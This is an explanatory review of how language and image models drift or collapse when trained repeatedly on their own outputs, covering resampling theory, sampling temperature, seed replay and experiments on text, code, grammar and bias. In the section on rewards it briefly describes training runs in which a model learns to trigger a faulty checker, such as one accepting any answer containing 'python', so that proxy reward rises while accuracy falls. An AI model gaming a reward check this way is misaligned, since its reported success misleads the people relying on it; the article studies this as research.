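# Distributional drift when language and vision models train on their own outputs without reliable rewards

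## What self-training is and how drift is measured

Self-training means updating a machine-learning model on outputs, labels or scores that the same model, or an earlier version of it, produced. For example, an image classifier can label unlabelled photographs and then learn from those labels, and a language model can solve mathematics problems, mark its own solutions and learn from the marks. Much of the appeal is lower cost. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points out that human-checked answers are expensive, and that they become hard to get once models match the experts in a field. Some self-training is unplanned, because datasets gathered from the web already contain material that earlier models made.

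Each round of self-training changes the model's output distribution, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. Drift is any such change, for better or worse. Model collapse is a narrower term for degradation over generations of training on model-made data. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) counted eight definitions of it across 28 papers. An accurate test of which outputs are good steers drift toward better outputs. Without one, performance may rise, stall or collapse.

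### The loop

Most self-training methods follow the same four steps. The model produces outputs or labels, these are scored or filtered, an optimiser updates the model on the result, and the process starts again with the updated model.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran this loop on text with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model built for mathematics. In each iteration, they sampled 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. Instead of using an answer key, they treated the most common final answer to each problem as correct. They gave a reward of 1 to every solution that ended in that answer and 0 to the others, then updated the model once.

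*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes an example with images. A user types a prompt into the image generator Midjourney, gets four pictures back, and picks one to enlarge. Only the enlarged pictures go into a public dataset called JourneyDB. If the next version of the generator trains on that dataset, it is training on Midjourney's own outputs, filtered by users' taste. The generator receives the pictures users chose, but no scores.

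The survey *Self-Improvement in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes self-improvement, which changes the model, from refinement, in which the model criticises and rewrites a response. Self-training is a form of self-improvement, so its effects carry over to later prompts, whereas refinement changes only the response being rewritten.

Self-training methods differ in how often they update the model. Some collect a whole dataset from one model and train a new generation on it. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), the code model StarCoder2-3B went from solving 27.4% of HumanEval+ programming problems to 10.4% after five rounds of this training on unfiltered output. Online training, which Shafayat and colleagues used, instead makes a small update after every batch and draws the next batch from the updated model. Training in generations provides a natural pause to inspect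 the data or mix in real data, meaning data from the target distribution rather than from a model in the loop. Online training has no such pause unless researchers add one.

### A model as a probability distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Sampling means drawing an output according to these probabilities. An image generator also defines a probability distribution, over pictures, which is usually easier to sample from than to write down.

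Sampling temperature, T, changes how strongly a model favors its more likely answers. It raises each answer's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4, it will answer A about 69% of the time at T = 0.5 and about 55% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, it always answers A. The model's parameters are the same at every temperature, so comparing the outputs of two generations means little unless both use the same temperature.

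Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. The formula is −Σ p log p, summed over the outcomes. With natural logarithms it comes to 0.67 for the 60/40 model, 0.69 for an even split and zero when one answer is certain. KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new × log(new / old)

The KL divergence is zero when the new and old distributions are identical. It is not symmetric, so swapping the two generally changes its value. In self-training, the usual reference is the starting model, so the KL divergence tracks how far the model has drifted from it. A fall in entropy shows that the distribution has narrowed, but not which answer the model now favors.

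### Rewards and the update

A gold reward comes from a trusted answer or check. A proxy reward replaces the gold reward and can disagree with it. For example, the vote among 32 solutions disagrees with the gold reward whenever the most common answer is wrong.

Policy-gradient training turns either kind into an update to the policy, which is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that chooses outputs. For each prompt, the model produces a group of rollouts, which are complete sampled answers. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. The update raises the log-probability of rollouts with positive advantages and lowers that of rollouts with negative ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If six of eight rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0, the average is 0.75, so the six each get an advantage of +0.25 and the other two each get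 −0.75. A popular variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Gupta and Joshi (2026) observe in *Checking the Checkers* that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including mistakes.

Many methods add a penalty for leaving the starting model. They look for the model that maximises

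average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. Setting the derivative to zero for each output, subject to the probabilities summing to one, makes the log of the new probability equal to the log of the old one plus reward/β plus a constant. Hence

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/β)

If answer A gets a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, with β = 1, A's weight becomes 0.6 × 2.72 = 1.63 and B's stays at 0.4. After rescaling, A has a probability of about 80% and B about 20%. The entropy drops from 0.67 to 0.50, and the KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.09. Halving β to 0.5 raises A's probability to 92%, and at β = 0.1 B's probability is nearly zero. Under this formula, two outputs with equal rewards keep their relative odds, and an output that starts at probability zero stays there.

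Retraining over successive generations leads to the same formula. Ferbach and colleagues modelled a user who picks one sample from many, with odds proportional to exp(reward), and a next generation that learns the picks perfectly. In the limit of many samples, each generation multiplies the old probabilities by exp(reward) and rescales them. After t generations, the result equals the penalised solution with β = 1/t. Five generations would take answer A from 60% to 99.6%, even though the model is never given the rewards. The change is slower when the user has fewer samples to choose from. With four pictures, for example, no picture's probability can grow more than fourfold in one generation.

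The formula describes an optimum, but real runs often don't reach it. He and colleagues take one gradient step per iteration, which moves the model only part of the way before they recompute the rewards. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the ideal distribution lies outside what the network can represent, a small β tends to push training towards a handful of valid outputs, losing the variety that the optimum would preserve. Some runs also use little or no penalty. Shafayat and colleagues set its coefficient at only 0.001, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) left it out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Such runs stay near their starting point mostly because of the size and number of their steps.

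### Measures for text

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that a model assigns to a test text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On real text, lower is better. Some experiments instead score a later generation's output under the original model, in which case a low value shows only that the output has become more predictable. Perplexity on real text can also miss drift because it depends on average loss, which Schaeffer and colleagues warn can hold steady while loss on rare cases gets worse.

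For tasks with right answers the basic number is accuracy over single samples, or pass@1. Researchers usually average it over many draws to reduce noise; He and colleagues use 32 per problem at temperature 0.6. The wider measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If a single sample is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a problem with p = 0.05 has a pass@64 of about 96%. Plugging an estimated p into this expression gives a biased result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, therefore drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and computed one minus the chance that k samples picked from the 200 are all wrong. They also found that the best temperature depends on k. For one of their models it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a varied set of attempts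 is more likely to include a correct one.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. For example, if a round of training shifts p from 0.5 to 0.6 on one problem and from 0.02 to 0 on another, average pass@1 rises from 26% to 30%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a milder case in which the rewards were accurate. Between epochs 5 and 20, pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, but pass@1 barely changed, going from 37.3% to 37.7%, so tracking pass@1 alone would have missed the decline.

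Pass@k also misses some changes, since it depends only on how often the model is right and not on how its answers vary. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on school arithmetic in two ways, with GRPO and by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct solutions. GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers per problem by 1.30 and fine-tuning raised it by 0.56, yet pass@32 was nearly the same, at 0.969 for GRPO and 0.972 for fine-tuning. Much of the gap in distinct answers reflects GRPO's higher accuracy, which leaves fewer wrong answers to count, but the GRPO model's correct solutions were also about 15% less varied in wording.

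### Measures for images

No answer key exists for a picture, so researchers compare collections. The standard tool is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. It passes real and generated images through Inception, an image-recognition network, and records the network's internal features for each picture. It then summarises each collection by the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features, as if they followed a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and computes

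FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Lower is better.

FID is zero for any two sets of images whose features have the same mean and covariance, however different the images look. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) optimised random noise to match the feature mean and covariance of real photographs. The resulting images were unrecognisable but scored 24.7, which is lower, and so better, than the 58.6 scored by held-out real photographs. FID also depends heavily on sample size. When Chen compared real images with other real images, the score was 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000, so FIDs from different papers are not directly comparable.

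Precision and recall replace the single score with two. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the region real images occupy, and it roughly measures realism. Recall is the share of real images that fall within the region generated images occupy, and it roughly measures coverage. In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) defined each region by putting a sphere around each image's feature vector, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour. They then compared several versions of the face generator StyleGAN. FID rated two of them about equally, although one made good faces with moderate variety and the other made varied faces that were nearly all broken. Separate scores are particularly useful for self-training, because a loop that keeps only favoured images is likely to gain precision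 and lose recall, which a single score may hide.

### Movement and performance

A shift in a model's distribution is different from a drop in its performance, though the two are often conflated in writing on self-training. KL divergence from the starting model and changes in entropy measure the shift. Measuring a drop in performance requires a gold reward or a comparison with real data.

Different measures of drift can disagree within a single run. When He and colleagues trained a model on agreement among its own answers, entropy fell faster than in training with true answers. Accuracy at first matched or beat the run with true answers, then dropped. Shafayat and colleagues saw KL divergence jump when accuracy collapsed, so a sudden jump deserves attention. Steady change, however, also occurs when training succeeds. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), ten generations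 of unfiltered self-training first raised and then lowered the compositionality of the models' language, meaning how regularly it builds complex expressions out of parts.

When the reward is unreliable, we can measure how far training moves a model but not whether the model becomes more accurate. In the two-answer example, rewarding A at β = 1 moves the model from 60/40 to 80/20. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80% if A is correct and falls from 40% to 20% if B is correct. The entropy, the KL divergence and the average proxy reward are the same in both cases.

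Over many prompts, the outcome depends on the kind of error. Suppose a checker randomly accepts a fraction a of bad answers and rejects a fraction b of good ones. The expected difference in reward between a good answer and a bad one then shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b. As long as this difference stays positive, training should still improve the model, only more slowly. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which rewards were flipped on 40% of questions, leaving a fifth of the original difference. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though the expected difference was still positive.

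Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, training with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. Wilson and colleagues find that randomly flipping up to 30% of gold labels left the direction of the update intact, while flipping the same fraction by a rule shared across prompts destroyed it. An error rate measured before training is therefore a poor guide to the result. With self-made rewards, the error rate also changes during training, because the model that supplies the reward changes at every step. In He and colleagues' runs, the proxy reward kept rising while its agreement with the gold reward fell.

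## How repeated sampling loses rare cases

In the simplest self-training loop, there is no reward, and each model learns to imitate the previous model's output. Nothing in this loop favours one output over another, but it still loses information because a finite sample rarely matches the distribution it came from, and rare outputs are usually the first to disappear.

### Categories

Suppose a model chooses among a fixed set of categories, such as words, and each new generation sets its probabilities to the frequencies in M samples from the last. If a category has probability q, all M samples miss it with probability

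(1 − q)^M

When q = 1/1000 and M = 1000, the chance that the sample misses the category is about 37%, even though the category appears once on average. If the sample misses it, the next model gives the category zero probability, so neither that model nor any later one can produce it. If the category survives the first round, it faces a similar risk in the next. The chance that it disappears within ten generations is about 84%, compared with 18% for a category that was ten times as common at the start. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proved that the time it takes to lose a word grows roughly in proportion to the word's count in the original data.

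Overall diversity falls much more slowly. One measure of it is H, the chance that two outputs of the model differ. Two outputs of the new model amount to two picks, with replacement, from the M samples. With probability 1/M both picks land on the same sample and must match. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the old model, which differ with probability H. On average, then,

H_new = (1 − 1/M) × H_old

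With M = 1000, H takes about 693 generations to halve, so losing a rare word in the first generation would barely change it. But the relevant M can be much smaller than the dataset. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula to a simple language model that learns next-word probabilities separately for each context. In that model, M is the number of samples that contain a given context, which may be small even in a large corpus.

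If the loop runs long enough, only one category remains. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows this by treating the loop as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. From any state there is some chance, however small, that all M samples fall into the same category. The next model then produces only that category, and so does every model after it. Because the loop can repeat without limit, this eventually happens with probability 1.

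A category's chance of eventually being the only one left equals its starting probability. Its expected frequency in the next sample equals its current probability, so its average probability over many runs never changes. Each run ends with that probability at either 1 or 0, so the average equals the share of runs that end at 1. For example, a model that begins by answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time will end up always answering A in 60% of runs and always answering B in the other 40%. Seddik and colleagues proved that the expected time until only one category remains is between order M and order M² generations, and their simulations suggest it is closer to M.

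Geneticists use the same mathematics, the Wright–Fisher model, to describe how gene variants disappear by chance from a finite population. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) also makes this connection. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) extended the argument from categories to exponential families, a broad class of statistical models, and found cases in which a single outside data point per generation prevents collapse.

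### A Gaussian fitted to its own samples

Shumailov and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the Gaussian distribution, which often stands in for continuous data such as images. Each generation draws M samples and uses their mean and variance (with the usual correction for bias) to define the next Gaussian. Over successive generations, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, and the expected squared Wasserstein-2 distance from the original distribution grows without limit. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

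In one dimension, Suresh and colleagues write each generation as two updates:

new mean = old mean + random error with variance (old variance)/M

new variance = old variance × χ²/(M − 1)

Here χ² is a chi-squared random variable with M − 1 degrees of freedom. Its mean is M − 1, so the variance is multiplied by a random factor that averages 1, and the expected variance never changes.

Almost every run still collapses, because the factors multiply. For example, a simpler factor that is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability also averages 1, but one rise and one fall leave the variance at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its starting value. After ten generations, a run with five rises and five falls has 0.24 times its starting variance, while the one run in 1,024 that rises every time has 58 times. Rare runs with such large increases keep the average variance at its starting value while the typical run shrinks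 towards zero.

The Gaussian's variance shrinks in the same way, but the factor multiplying it each generation is much closer to 1. The logarithm of that factor averages about −1/M, where M is the number of samples per generation, so the logarithm of the variance drifts downwards. The typical variance halves about every 69 generations with 100 samples, and about every 690,000 generations with a million.

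The mean also drifts. Because the expected variance stays constant, each generation adds the original variance divided by M to the mean's expected squared distance from its starting point. With 100 samples, the root-mean-square distance reaches one original standard deviation after 100 generations and keeps growing, which explains the second part of the theorem. In any single run, however, the steps shrink along with the variance, and Suresh and colleagues show that the mean settles at a finite value. The expected distance grows without limit only because of rare runs in which the variance became very large before it collapsed.

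Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the theorem is therefore easy to misread. The distance grows because the mean wanders, not because the tails vanish. In their formula, the variance's contribution to the distance goes to zero. In a collapsed run, that contribution actually approaches the original variance, but it stays bounded, so their point holds.

Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, removed the wandering mean by assuming that every generation knows the true mean and estimates only the variance. The same split appears. After T generations the expected squared error of the variance is

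((1 + 2/M)^T − 1) × (original variance)²

which grows without limit, while the probability that the variance is below any given threshold approaches 1. An error averaged over many runs is thus a poor guide to what will happen in one.

Larger samples slow this process, and samples that grow fast enough can keep the error bounded. When only the mean is estimated and the variance is fixed at 1, each generation adds 1/M to the expected squared error, where M is the sample size. The total grows without limit if M stays constant, and does so more slowly if M rises in proportion to the generation number, so Xu and colleagues conclude that M must grow faster than that. Doubling M every generation limits the final error to twice that of the first model. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied a simplified image-generating diffusion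 model and needed the sample size to grow with the fourth power of the generation number to control its error bound. Both growth rates soon require very large samples, which is one reason to keep real data in the mix instead.

### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues identify three sources of error, and they consider finite sampling the main one. The error it causes would vanish with unlimited samples.

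The second is limited expressiveness, meaning the model cannot represent the true distribution. For example, a single Gaussian fitted to data with two separate peaks puts probability in the gap between them, where there may be no data. On its own, this error occurs only once, because the second generation learns from a single Gaussian, which another single Gaussian can match exactly.

The third source of error is imperfect learning. The training algorithm or its objective may favour certain solutions even with unlimited data and a flexible enough model. This error can push every generation in the same direction, so it doesn't average out as sampling noise does. It can also offset the other errors.

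Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, compared small neural networks with the Wright–Fisher model of pure resampling. Networks that generated sequences gave some probability to sequences they had never seen. They lost diversity more slowly than the model predicts, but also retained spurious variants. An image autoencoder trained on handwritten digits concentrated on its most common types of image and lost diversity faster than predicted, going from thirty types to one within fifteen generations.

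The rule that a lost category cannot return holds strictly only for models that copy frequencies exactly. A neural network can give some probability to an output that was missing from its training data, but that probability comes from the network's general tendencies, not from a record of how common the output used to be. In Gilestro's sequence networks, counting the surviving rare types understated how much the models had degraded.

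### Low temperature and beam search

Finite sampling removes outputs at random, and rare ones are the most likely to be lost. Some methods of generating text favour the likeliest outputs in every model generation, which would narrow the distribution in a predictable direction even with unlimited samples.

Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. If each new model learns these perfectly, the original probabilities have in effect been raised to the power (1/T)^t after t generations. At T = 0.8 and t = 10, the power is 1.25^10, or about 9.3. With two possible outcomes, one that starts at 0.6 rises to 0.62 after one generation, 0.78 after five and 0.98 after ten. An outcome that starts at one in a thousand, with a single alternative, falls to about 10^−28 after ten generations. Under plain resampling, the less likely answer in the 60/40 model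 would eventually become the only one left in 40% of runs, but at low temperature this never happens.

Some experiments are hard to interpret because their sampling settings could also remove rare cases. Guo and colleagues found that low-frequency language variants disappeared before common ones during self-training, as we would expect from random loss. However, they used a default temperature of 0.8 and cut off the least likely tokens, and both choices would remove rare variants first even without sampling noise.

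Beam search favors probable text even more strongly than low-temperature sampling does. It repeatedly extends a fixed number of partial texts and keeps only the most probable results, so it always produces the same output for a given prompt. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) showed that it tends to get stuck in repetition even without retraining. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search to generate the data for their language-model experiment, so finite sampling may not be the only cause of the degradation they saw. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search.

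In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) compared several of these methods. They retrained two small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on the models' own continuations of Wikipedia articles and compared generation 0 with generation 9. At temperature 0.9, a diversity score, which is lower when a text repeats itself more, fell from 88 to 25 for GPT-2 and from 83 to 24 for SmolLM2. With plain sampling at temperature 1, it didn't fall for either model. Beam search raised SmolLM2's perplexity on real text from 13 to 89, while plain sampling raised it from 13 to 15.

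Plain sampling did not protect GPT-2 as well. Its perplexity rose from 29 to 59, and its score for similarity to human text fell from 90 to 7, even though its output was more varied than before. Low temperature explains the repetition in these runs, but not all of the damage.

### Replayed random numbers

The theory so far assumes that each generation draws fresh random samples. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that a common software setting can violate this assumption and make collapse much faster.

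The problem arises in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose a token, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number, which favors tokens with small random numbers. For any single prompt, this samples exactly from the model's distribution. But if the user sets one seed (the starting value for a random-number generator) for a whole batch, every prompt gets the same random numbers at the same position in the text.

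The effect can be large. Averaged over the numbers its competitors might get, a token with probability p and random number x wins with probability

exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

If a token's probability p is 0.1 and its random number x is 0.05, the token is sampled about 64% of the time instead of 10%. About one token in twenty gets a number that small. When all prompts share the number, the token appears at the same position in many unrelated texts, and fine-tuning on those texts raises its probability. If the next generation uses the same seed, the token gets the same small number again and starts from a higher probability.

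Liu and Han tested this by varying whether prompts shared a seed and whether the seeds repeated in every generation. In each generation the model continued 4,200 prompts, a filter kept 2,100 of the texts, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. The table gives the share of four-word sequences that were unique after three generations. This share was at least 0.98 at the start.

| Seed shared by all prompts | Seeds repeat each generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
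|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Diversity collapsed only when the seed was both shared and repeated. The random error then favors the same tokens in every generation, so the error no longer averages out. Seven models from five families showed the same difference between a repeated shared seed and independent seeds.

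Changing the seed afterwards only partly repairs the model. When Liu and Han gave each prompt its own seed after three generations of replay, StableLM-2-1.6B recovered to 0.82, but a phrase that had appeared in every text still appeared in 46% of texts because the model had learned it.

Replay doesn't explain every fast collapse. It had no visible effect at temperature 0.7 in the two models tested, and three of the eight models became incoherent within three generations even with independent seeds. Most conditions had only one run, and all the models had only 1 to 4 billion parameters. Liu and Han found the same seed setting in one published model-collapse pipeline, where three quarters of the texts released for one iteration were copies that occurred 54 to 60 times each. They did not determine how much this affected the published results. New experiments can avoid replay simply by giving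 every prompt its own seed.

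## What text and image generators lose when trained on their own output

Resampling theory predicts that rare outputs disappear first, but not how quickly a real generator degrades or which abilities decline. Researchers have studied both questions by training text and image generators on their own unscored output. In most of these experiments, each generation learned only from synthetic data.

### Early experiments with small language models

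Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. Fine-tuning it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34. They then cut the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for 64 tokens using beam search, and trained the next model on the continuations. They did this for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times.

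Perplexity on the real articles rose by 20 to 28 points when no real data was kept. Adding a random 10% of the original data in every generation kept the rise small. The runs with real data also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the smaller rise may not be due only to the real data.

One of the prompts was a passage about medieval church towers. The original fine-tuned model continued it with more church architecture, generation 5 with a long list of languages, and generation 9 with jackrabbits whose tails came in different colours. Shumailov and colleagues suspected that repetition like this might explain the damage, so they reran the experiment with a penalty on repeated phrases, but the results got worse and perplexity doubled.

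One objection to calling this collapse is that perplexity levelled off. After nine generations it was between about 54 and 62, roughly half its value before any fine-tuning, so the models had kept much of what they learned from Wikipedia. This may be partly because the prompts in every generation were passages from the real articles, which kept some real text in the loop.

In a similar experiment, Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on its own output for ten generations. Perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 30.9 to 23.0 in the first two generations, jumped to 50.1 in generation 4, and then rose by about 26 points per generation to 208, without leveling off. A run with 10% real data ended at 29.7.

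Zhang argues that entropy gives an early warning because it was already falling while perplexity improved. But perplexity may have improved simply because the models were still learning from real Wikipedia text. In Zhang's main experiment, on short stories, the synthetic share of the training data rose in steps and reached 100% only in generation 4. If the GPT-2 run followed the same schedule, the jump in perplexity came in the first generation trained without real text.

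A language model updated continuously on its own output can quickly collapse into repetition. Herel and Mikolov (2024), in *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, updated GPT-2 after every passage it generated. In one run, the model was repeating nearly identical sentences after 100 updates, and they stopped it at 133. Its loss on its own text fell almost to zero while its loss on Wikipedia rose. Collapse happened sooner with higher learning rates and with larger versions of the model, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

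### A larger model and the conflict in earlier results

Other studies had reported that language models improve when they train on their own text. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, noticed that these studies differed from those that found collapse in several ways at once. They usually tested capable models on practical tasks and used carefully designed prompts or filters, whereas the collapse studies usually let small models generate freely and measured perplexity.

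To separate these factors, Nakamura and colleagues combined capable models with a simple method. They used the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models whose pre-training data is public. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens and then continued its pre-training on them. It generated text either with no prompt or after the first 3 or 64 tokens of a passage from its original training data. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading, and the perplexity on the original training data.

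| Model | Prompt | Benchmark average, start → round 3 | Perplexity, start → round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 59.9 → 58.6 | 11.04 → 11.84 |
| 7B | 3 tokens | 59.9 → 58.4 | 11.04 → 11.99 |
| 7B | 64 tokens | 59.9 → 59.0 | 11.04 → 12.01 |
| 13B | None | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 10.24 |
| 13B | 3 tokens | 65.3 → 63.1 | 9.61 → 10.07 |
| 13B | 64 tokens | 65.3 → 63.6 | 9.61 → 10.12 |

Both measures got worse in every setting, though far less than in the experiments with small models. Perplexity improved only once, falling from 9.61 to 9.32 after one unprompted round with the 13B model. In a separate comparison in the same paper, that round made perplexity slightly worse, so the improvement may not be real.

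Filtering didn't produce a gain either. Nakamura and colleagues had the 7B model write three times as much text as they needed, then kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. Keeping the middle third worked best, but after one round the benchmark average was unchanged at 59.9.

They also tested whether further training was itself the problem by training the models on real text. One round raised the 7B model's average to 60.6 with one corpus and 66.3 with another, but the 13B model did not improve. Its average afterwards was 65.3 or 65.1, less than a point above the 64.5 it scored after a round on its own text.

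These results make two explanations of the earlier conflict less likely, because they show that model collapse, in the sense of falling performance, also occurs in models that aren't tiny and on measures other than perplexity. Nakamura and colleagues conclude by elimination that successful self-improvement depends on outside information that people supply, for instance through well-designed prompts and filters. Their own perplexity filter added none, because it relied on the model's own probabilities. They didn't test a more elaborate pipeline on the same models.

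### Code

Code is a useful test case because a program either passes or fails its tests. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* reports five rounds of self-training for four code models, including StarCoder2-3B. In each round, the model wrote programs and then trained for 3,000 steps on 5,000 of them. Some runs used unfiltered programs. Others used a fixed filter that either required programs to compile or applied simple rules about length and repetition.

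The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short programming tasks. For each model, it shows the filter with the better final score on HumanEval+.

| Model | Test | Start | Round 5, no filter | Round 5, fixed filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder (1.1B) | HumanEval+ | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 |
| | MBPP+ | 29.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | HumanEval+ | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 |
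| | MBPP+ | 49.2 | 17.2 | 9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | HumanEval+ | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 |
| | MBPP+ | 58.2 | 8.2 | 12.7 |
| Code Llama-7B | HumanEval+ | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 |
| | MBPP+ | 38.8 | 21.4 | 9.0 |

All four models ended well below their starting scores, with or without a filter. Qwen2.5-Coder was the best at the start but the worst on HumanEval+ after five unfiltered rounds, so starting out stronger did not prevent the decline. Part of the decline may be due to overfitting, since the models trained for 3,000 steps on only 5,000 programs.

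The filters improved five of the eight final scores and lowered the other three. They also changed the training data. In the last round with Qwen2.5-Coder, 90% of the programs that passed the compile filter ran successfully, compared with 33% without a filter, though a program that runs can still solve the wrong problem.

### Sentence structure

Perplexity is also a poor guide to which parts of a language a model is losing. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, Liu (2026) counted how often 17 features of grammar, wording and punctuation appeared as five models of 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters trained on their own text for ten rounds. In each round, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them once.

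Liu sorted the features by structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations a feature needs. Words such as "however" have depth 0 because a writer can add them to almost any sentence. The regular past tense has depth 1, passives and questions have depth 2, and the subjunctive, as in "if she were here", has depth 3.

In GPT-2, connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled in frequency. Hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44% and em-dashes by 29%. Question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%.

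Some common measures of complexity rose, even though the writing contained fewer questions and passives. Words got longer, vocabulary became more varied, and the trees that represent each sentence's grammar got deeper. The sampling settings may have contributed, because Liu used a mild penalty on repetition, which encourages a varied vocabulary.

Depth alone doesn't explain all the changes in GPT-2's output, since exclamation marks have depth 0 and still almost vanished. A shift toward formal essays would explain several of the changes, because such essays contain many connecting words and few questions or exclamations. It wouldn't explain the loss of passives, which are common in formal prose.

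The evidence linking depth to rate of loss is also stronger across the five models together than in any one of them. The rank correlation was 0.54 overall (1 would be a perfect match), but 0.37 in GPT-2 alone, which was not statistically significant. When Liu trained a model on human text instead, the correlation was close to zero, so ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to be the cause. But individual features often behaved differently between models. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, question marks rose by 44% and parentheses by 723%.

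Liu also found that a feature's original frequency only weakly predicted its loss, with a correlation of 0.23. This seems to conflict with resampling theory and with the results of Guo and colleagues, who tracked 50 grammatical constructions through ten generations of LLaMA-2-7B. They divided the constructions into four groups by frequency, and the rarest group kept 32% of its original entropy while the most common kept 88%. Irregular verbs followed the same pattern. Rare forms had become regular by generation 3, with "wrung" turning into "wringed", but "went" mostly survived to generation 10.

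The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. The constructions that Guo and colleagues saw disappear first, such as rhetorical questions and sentences like "it was Mary who left", are complex as well as rare. Liu's list contained only 17 features, many of them punctuation marks, so it is a weak test of the effect of frequency. The experiments also differed in that Liu kept training the same model, whereas Guo and colleagues returned to the original model in every generation and passed on only the text. Separating the effects of rarity and complexity would require testing constructions that are rare but simple, or common but complex.

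### Social bias

Self-training can also strengthen stereotypes. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) studied this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, and about 28,000 short biographies of people in 28 professions. They trained the model on the real biographies, then spent five rounds having it write new ones and training it on those. They gave it either the first 30 tokens of a real biography to continue or three complete biographies as examples.

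In the bias test, the model read a real biography and chose which of two related professions, such as nurse or physician, the person had. The equal-opportunity gap summarizes how much the model's accuracy differed between men and women in each profession. It is zero when the model is equally accurate for both.

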